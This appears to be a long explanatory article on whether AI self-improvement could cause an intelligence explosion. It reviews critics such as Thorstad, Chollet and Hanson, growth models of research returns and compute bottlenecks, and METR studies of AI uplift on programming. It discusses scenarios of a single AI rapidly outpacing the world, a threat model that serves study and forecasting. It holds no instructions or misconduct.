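Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the hypothesis that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. In a model by Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such claims start out improbable and need correspondingly strong evidence.

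He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, which leaves harder ones for those who come later, whether human or AI. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more.

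The best reply is that all of this is true, but the number of researchers would grow too. When an AI company doubles the efficiency of its software, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the next one requires three times as much research, twice as many researchers will need 18 months, and progress slows. If it requires only 15 per cent more, they will need about seven months, and progress speeds up.

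Thorstad's example is closer to the second case. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in difficulty works out to about 15 per cent per doubling. His evidence of diminishing returns is therefore compatible with an explosion, provided that AI does the research and nothing else slows it down. He comes close to conceding this in a footnote, where he explains that his claim concerns the results of a fixed amount of research, not how much research machines will supply.

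Chips differ from software, though, partly because chipmakers also needed factories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports inconclusive evidence that returns to software research may be high enough for runaway growth. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion requires high enough returns to making AI both cheaper to run and more capable. Thorstad's objection could therefore rule out any software-driven explosion, but only if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

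Thorstad has softened his wording but has not changed his mind. In the 2022 working paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence". In the 2024 version, he called them "undersupported" and said they deserve "low credence". He stood by the paper in an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety. He also complained that people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, which involves neither accelerating growth nor vastly superhuman machines, to back away from their earlier claims.

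Some proponents may be retreating from earlier claims about the growth curve, but Chalmers has no such claim to retract. In 2010 he was already using "singularity" for an explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not intelligence went to infinity. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also separates the two claims. It treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but it accepts as credible a burst of self-improvement large and fast enough to matter for safety.

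### Bottlenecks, limits and measurements

Thorstad next objects that one slow part can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, power stations and factories, and nobody can speed up all of them by a factor of thousands overnight.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might make their progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments. That would still be an upheaval, with a decade of progress in about ten weeks. But an intelligence explosion requires progress to keep getting faster, not just one large speed-up.

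Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which Chalmers quotes, depends on each round of improvement taking less time than the last. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles every two years, so once AIs do the work at double speed, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The times add up to four years, by which point speed is infinite. Yudkowsky later abandoned this argument. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the general point that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time for each round shrinks towards zero. If every round needs a month of training, progress could still be extraordinarily fast, but it could not become infinite at a finite date.

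Physical limits are a weaker objection. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that rapid growth usually levels off. A famous model from 1960 projected that world population would become infinite in 2026, but late in that year it is a little over eight billion. AI will presumably level off somewhere too, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. If the limit is far above human intelligence, an explosion can happen before machines reach it.

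Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power led to only linear gains in programs' ratings.

Ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of winning. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and another 400 points makes that a hundred to one. Chalmers had noticed a version of this problem, writing that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. To find out whether AI progress is compounding, researchers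 need to measure how much faster each generation makes the work of building the next.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He expected civilisation to produce superhuman AI eventually, but thought that no such AI could then rapidly improve itself on its own. He saw a mind as one part of a larger system that includes a body, a culture and tools. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world.

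Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage reply to the essay is strongest on that last point. He argues that the differences between people are tiny compared with the differences between possible minds. The smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but nobody could have inferred from this that people would never reach the Moon.

Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem, and concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky answered that the real world isn't an even mixture of every possible problem, because it contains patterns. Suppose a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. A simple rule that isn't given this figure, but adjusts its estimate after each flip, gets close to it within a couple of hundred flips. The rule would work just as well if the coin landed heads 7 per cent of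 the time. It is therefore more general than a rule that always guesses 73 per cent, and a person, who can also spot repeating sequences, is more general still.

Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience, but says this leaves open whether it needs three days or three decades. The amount probably depends on the kind of work. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game, because it could play against itself millions of times, but nobody can run millions of clinical trials in three days. So Chollet's objection is weak where a computer can check the results, as it often can in programming, and much stronger where people have to wait for results from the real world.

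Chollet's other main argument is that science already improves itself, yet progresses at a roughly steady pace despite growing effort. He says physicists achieved no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history and blamed human bureaucracy, which explains little. His better reply was that people have to learn everything again in each generation, while an AI can copy what another AI knows. He also cited the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time, against Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems can't do so. The example refutes that claim, but growth of a few per cent a year is much slower than an intelligence explosion would be.

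In January 2025 Chollet co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that aims to build AGI. This fits his view that superhuman AI is possible, but not his 2017 suggestion that it would take centuries. It isn't a retraction of his case against an intelligence explosion.

### One system or many innovators

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations, which rivals copy, buy and sell, so a project that pulled slightly ahead would still depend on everyone else's tools and ideas.

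His best example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart built tools to help people build better tools, and hoped the gains would compound. His inventions spread worldwide, but his team did not gain control of the world.

Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart improved only the tools, while a self-improving AI would also improve the mind using them. He also doubts that combining many minds achieves very much. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online, with four strong players advising them. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently. But this was one game, and chess gives a large group few chances to divide up the work in the way a company or a scientific field can.

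Since then, rival companies have mostly stayed within months of one another, as Hanson would have expected. But they reached broad abilities largely by training big general systems, with much less hand-built knowledge than he thought necessary, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better. Hanson repeated his main objections in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

Hanson accepts that growth could explode. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years or so under industry, and he has suggested that machine minds could one day shorten the doubling time to months or weeks. He objects to the idea that one project would produce this growth alone. Someone who accepts his whole argument should still expect a Singularity, but with ownership spread among many parties.

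### If intelligence is not a single scale

In an article on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had given a talk on AI, AI+ and AI++ without defining any of them. Chalmers's paper does define them, but only by comparing levels of intelligence, and many researchers deny that intelligence is one thing that can be higher or lower.

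Chalmers therefore made a second version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability, such as skill at programming, that machines can use to create machines with more of it. It also requires that enough of this ability brings with it another that people care about, such as skill at science. If both conditions hold, both abilities explode. Thorstad accepts this reply. He told the podcast that if machines quickly surpassed people on a hundred tests of reasoning, it would not be very reassuring to hear that this wasn't "intelligence".

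The reply leaves a gap, because an AI might become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at diplomacy, or at judging what is worth doing. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and considers it an open question. The result might be an explosion in some abilities and very little change in others.

### What recent results have changed

Other critics point out that no explosion has happened. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, sixty years after Good's paper, no AI system had sustained self-improvement and people had devised every major advance in AI design. That is some evidence against an imminent explosion. But Good expected one only after machines had surpassed people at designing machines, so its absence in 1985 or 2005 is almost no evidence against his argument.

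El Louadi's figures are less persuasive. He notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose about fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. He also charts progress as smooth, but he calculated the chart's main line from the growth of computing power and a smooth formula, so it could not have shown a sudden acceleration even if one had occurred.

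Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a newsletter article responding to the scenario *AI 2027*, found no sign that language models would follow AlphaGo far beyond human ability. Chollet had likewise described the AI of 2017 as confined to extremely narrow tasks. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which undermines such claims. Anyone who still thinks machines can't exceed human ability needs to explain why the limit applies to building AI but not to mathematics.

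These successes do not show that the gains compound. AlphaGo Zero passed the best human players in days, but it never designed a successor, and Yudkowsky himself said that it involved nothing he would call a self-improving AI. A machine could likewise prove a hundred theorems and still be only slightly better than its makers at building the next machine.

| Objection | What it counts against | After recent results |
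|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot match or exceed people | Any explosion | Much weaker |
| Ideas get harder to find | Any explosion, if difficulty rises fast enough | Still stands |
| Experiments, factories and energy cause delays | A near or very fast explosion | Still stands |
| Physics sets limits | Endless growth | Still stands, but the limits may be remote |
| Intelligence depends on its surroundings | Any explosion led by one machine | Weaker where computers can check the work |
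| Many innovators share progress | One project leaving the rest behind | Still stands |
| Intelligence is not a single scale | An explosion in every ability at once | Little changed |
| No explosion has happened yet | A near explosion | Weaker |

### Nielsen's multiplication

Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, offered a way to turn such disagreements into numbers. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, had met intelligent people who were certain that the Singularity was nonsense and others who were just as certain that it was vitally important. He divided Vinge's scenario into three steps, each of which can happen only if the one before it does:

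- A: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: this transforms the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

The chance of C is then p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B), where p(B|A) means the chance of B if A happens. For each step, Nielsen asked what range of probabilities a reasonable sceptic or enthusiast could defend, given how little anyone understood about brains or AI.

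| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, if A happens | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, if B happens | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

Nielsen kept his probabilities away from 0 and 1 because people are usually too sure of themselves. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. He thought that even a 0.2 per cent chance, or one in 500, was high enough to make the Singularity a serious possibility.

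People who differ only moderately about each step towards the Singularity can differ widely about whether it will happen, because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. If there are three steps, someone who gives each a probability of 50 per cent ends up with 12.5 per cent overall, while someone who gives each 70 per cent ends up with 34 per cent. At 40 and 80 per cent per step, the totals are 6 and 51 per cent.

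The method is also biased toward smaller totals when a writer divides a story into more steps, because people are reluctant to give any single step a probability close to 1. Nielsen's total also leaves out other routes to a transformed world, such as millions of human-level machines that never improve themselves very quickly.

Recent progress mostly affects step A. If a reader now gives it a probability of 0.95, leaving some room for war or collapse, and keeps Nielsen's widest ranges for the other steps, the overall probability ranges from about 2 to 77 per cent. This raises the sceptic's minimum almost tenfold but barely changes the enthusiast's maximum. Most of the remaining disagreement is about step B, the step to which Thorstad's objections apply.

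Nielsen thinks a reasonable person can't assign that step a probability much below 0.1 without a deep insight into why self-improvement must fail. Thorstad thinks a low probability is appropriate until someone gives strong reasons to expect success. They draw opposite conclusions from similar ignorance, partly because they are judging different claims. Thorstad is considering whether growth will accelerate through several orders of magnitude, and a claim that specific deserves a low starting probability. Nielsen asks only whether machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people, which could happen in many more ways.

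## Growth models: when self-improvement speeds up and when it stalls

Once AI does its own research, progress speeds up or stalls depending on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The economist Charles Jones put both effects into an equation in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies, and researchers now apply it to AI software.

### The basic model

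Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let E be research effort and g the growth rate of A. Jones's equation is then:

g = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but if it is 0.5, doubling them raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, because they duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, the effect Thorstad emphasised. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort rises.

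While people do the research, E depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes g proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

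In this model each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If λ is 1 and β is 1.2, r is 0.83 and each takes 1.15 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the two cases run like this:

| Doubling | β = 0.8 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
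| Fifth | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| All ten together | 35 months (5.8 times the first) | 121 months (about 20 times the first) |

Even the slowing process completes ten doublings in ten years, which makes the software about a thousand times as efficient. Such a process can also start quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

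In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that even infinitely many of them add up to only 7.7 times the first. Under the simple equation, efficiency therefore becomes infinite after 46 months. This can't happen in practice, because after 87 doublings a training run that now takes 10^26 arithmetic operations would need less than one. Long before that, ideas must get harder to find than a constant β allows. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore uses a model in which r falls as software approaches its limits, so that progress eventually slows. The simple equation could still be a good guide to the years before that, much as exponential growth describes bacteria well until they run out of food.

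### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. They measured efficiency by converting each version's gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. This gave 255 data points and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

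For the other four, they had only a single average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by counting the authors who published on the subject.

| Software | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
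| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it rests on weak data. Erdil and colleagues took the rate of progress from a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The vision estimate is based on the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate on how much practice a system needs, but the model requires the computing power needed to run one. The estimates also depend on the method. For chess, simply dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort gives 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gave the chess result the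 most weight and found no strong evidence that software alone could sustain runaway growth.

The chess figures also show that r determines whether successive doublings take more or less time, but not how quickly that time changes. Stockfish's r is almost the same as in the slowing case above, but its λ and β are only 0.39 and 0.48. If AI took over that research, each doubling would take 6 per cent longer than the last, and ten doublings would take about 13 times as long as the first, compared with 20 times in the slowing case.

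Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later added language models. Their central estimates of r for vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it down.

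Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, were more sceptical about their own numbers. They had counted published papers on language, but language models also use ideas from other fields, such as a way of connecting layers that came from computer vision. They then measured research inputs using OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers from late 2022. Efficiency in the field roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's computing spend grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. With a weight of two-thirds on computing, combined inputs grew slightly more than threefold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

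Forethought guessed that r is currently between about 1 and 4. It raised the historical estimates by a factor of up to two for improvements that developers add after the main training, and by perhaps another factor of two because software also gives AI new abilities. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of computers, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements, and they are as large as the differences between the estimates.

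None of these estimates settles whether r is above 1. They also don't measure what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion, because the model makes AI researchers more numerous rather than more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would achieve little. Ord calls what the model describes an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but this holds only if AI researchers have everything else they need.

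### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments limit progress, adding more AI researchers without more computing power will soon stop helping.

Economists describe this with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, human or artificial. With equal weights on the two, research effort is:

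E = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to E = 2/(1/K + 1/L). Start from a balanced position where K and L are both 1, so that E is also 1. Doubling L raises E to 1.33. As L grows without limit, 1/L shrinks to nothing and E approaches 2. Unlimited research labour can therefore only double output.

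Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Effort with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The second row corresponds to a case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. Even with that cap, ten years of progress would take about four months.

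The value of σ also changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, AI labour can replace missing compute, and the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the work compounds, so r multiplied by that share must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put the share at about a third, so central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 give products of 0.4 to 0.63, well short of 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which is hard to believe.

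### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If companies minimise their costs, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises for each 1 per cent fall in the price of compute relative to wages.

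They collected headcounts, wages, the rental prices of AI chips, and estimates of the compute each company used for training. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They then ran the calculation in two ways:

| | What researchers combine with their labour | Estimate of σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Raw computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Frontier experiments | Experiments about as large as the company's biggest training runs | −0.10 | 0.18 |

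In the baseline version, compute and labour are close substitutes, so a software explosion is possible. In the other, they are close to perfect complements, so more AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. The estimate of σ in this second version is negative, which is impossible in the theory, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both results come from the fact that wages became a smaller share of these companies' research spending. Computing power got much cheaper over the period. If raw computing is what matters, the companies bought a lot more of it when its price fell, as they would if it could replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at that scale rose even faster than wages. If those experiments are what matters, the companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more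 expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

The second version is probably closer to how these companies work, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

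The baseline estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. It fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold.

The remaining question is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reported that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. That favours the second version. But Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Better software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of any given size.

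Learning from small experiments helps less than it seems to, though, because the gain comes only once. A company that can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many useful experiments, but to keep escaping the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. They might, since planning experiments well is itself a kind of research. Chan and colleagues, whose group includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that software alone could not produce an explosion if the necessary experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

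A very low σ for raw computing is nevertheless hard to reconcile with history. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if the two inputs were nearly perfect complements, one of them should have become almost useless. This argument doesn't count against the frontier-experiments version, because the largest training runs have grown as well.

### Explosion, one-off speed-up or fizzle

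Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as though a slightly better AI could instantly start using its new abilities to improve itself. In reality, improvement happens in rounds. An AI helps to build its successor, which developers must train and test before it can start work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Infinite growth at a finite date requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and shrinking towards zero is not enough to guarantee this. The total gain must also grow without limit, although each round's gain can be small.

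Neither condition can make up for the other, and whether the first holds can depend on a difference too small for any measurement of real training times to detect. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many rounds fit into about a century.

The main possibilities are:

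| How long rounds take | What each round adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They shrink towards zero fast enough | Gains that never stop adding up | Infinite growth at a finite date, on paper |
| They cannot fall below some minimum | A larger and larger percentage | Faster than exponential growth, but never infinite |
| They fall to a minimum and stay there | The same percentage each time | A one-off speed-up, followed by steady growth at the new rate |
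| They stay above some minimum | Gains that shrink towards nothing | A fizzle |

Ord finds the third result quite plausible. Progress would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened each round, and then settle into very fast exponential growth. It would eventually level off, perhaps because of limits on computer chips, training data or neural networks, and perhaps far below the highest possible intelligence.

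Whether the third result counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Ord's argument makes the first kind look very unlikely but leaves the second possible. He also warns that a constant tenfold speed-up in progress could bring many of the same dangers.

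### Training runs, chip factories and laboratories

The largest training runs currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the accelerating case above, the sixth doubling takes three months. If every doubling requires a new three-month training run, the acceleration ends at that point, a little over two years after the start. The result is a one-off speed-up of the kind Ord describes, with efficiency growth rising from fourfold a year to sixteenfold.

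Developers could avoid some of the delay. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, developers could use part of the gain to cut training time to a third and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. They could also improve a finished model with further training, or improve the software that lets it use tools. Some of these loops take only seconds, but Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

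*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines such delays and the rising difficulty of research into a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. The comparison illustrates why delays matter, since an epidemic in which each patient infects two others is far more dangerous if this happens within three days rather than three months.

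Tasks that only people can do also cause delay. The basic model has no such tasks, because AI does all the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an improvement in the technology both makes AI research cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that still need a person. The tasks are complements, so cheaper AI labour has less and less effect while people still have to do some of them.

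New chips would ease the compute bottleneck, because doubling both compute and labour doubles research effort in the CES formula whatever the value of σ. Returns to chip research have also been high. Forethought cites an r of about 5 for AI chips, though it thinks this may be an overestimate. But the slowest rounds of improvement are very long, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

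Physical experiments slow medicine more than they slow AI research, so AI could become much better at improving AI while medical progress sped up only a little. Cunningham and colleagues call this a difference between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. The Singularity would change the whole world only if AI gained broad capabilities.

### What to measure

The most useful experiment would multiply research labour while holding compute fixed. Ho and Whitfill suggest varying compute instead, by giving researchers randomly chosen budgets and counting the new ideas each group finds. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. An experiment that varies labour or compute would have to cover a wide range. In the CES table, doubling the labour raises effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2, a gap that ordinary noise could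 hide. With a hundred times the labour, effort doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises thirtyfold if it is 2. Even that range might not separate a σ of 0.83, where effort rises sixfold and has a ceiling, from a σ of 1, where it rises tenfold and has no ceiling.

AI companies will soon have better data than anyone has used, because their AI systems are doing a growing share of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord would also have them publish the generation times of their models.

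Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how far away the threshold is. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their model, progress starts to accelerate by itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the current figure at about 9 per cent, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and think it is rising. The estimate is rough, and engineers may misjudge how much faster they work. A company could improve it by measuring how long its researchers take to reach the same result with each new model.

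Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that better scores on ordinary tests would not show whether AI is getting better at improving AI. Some measures are also misleading near the top of their scale. A system whose average time between mistakes goes to infinity has only stopped making mistakes on that set of tasks, and may still lack other abilities.

No set of measurements can prove that an explosion will continue, because σ and r may change as AI improves. Growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months would show that progress was speeding up, but Ord notes that even if this pattern lasted for ever, growth would not become infinite at any date. Still, if a company increased its AI research labour a hundredfold on the same computers and the pace of progress barely doubled, software alone would be very unlikely to cause an explosion at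 that company. If progress became thirty times as fast, and later models kept shortening the time to each new doubling, the compute bottleneck would no longer be a good reason to doubt an explosion.

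## Controlled tests of AI on research and programming work

AI can set off an intelligence explosion only if it can do AI research, and much of that research is programming. In the best-known experiment on programmers, run by the nonprofit METR in early 2025, developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (METR, 2026). The 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

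The METR uplift study did not give a precise estimate for programmers in general. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumed that results would differ between groups of developers as much as they do between trials in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, a repeat with the same AI could have found anything from a 55 per cent decrease in the time developers took to a 193 per cent increase. The developers' mistake about their own speed is the more useful finding today, because it is a reason to be careful with engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, including the ones Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate how close AI research is to accelerating by itself.

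METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

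A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5 per cent of the time, and one task that takes her 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would halve her total time, from 38 hours to about 19. If she left the long task out of the trial, the measured saving would be only 5 per cent.

Researchers can prevent this by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) or Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

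That is a big difference for models released four months apart. However, nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't replace the 2025 result. It also covers only one kind of work, speeding up scripts. If that takes a third of a researcher's hours, doing it 1.8 times as fast saves only about 15 per cent of the total.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR also measures what AI can do without help. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it times skilled people on software tasks, has an AI attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

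p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the AI succeeds on 80 per cent of 10-hour tasks, 20 per cent of 160-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of tasks that take about 24 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks near that length, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again after a failure doesn't always help.

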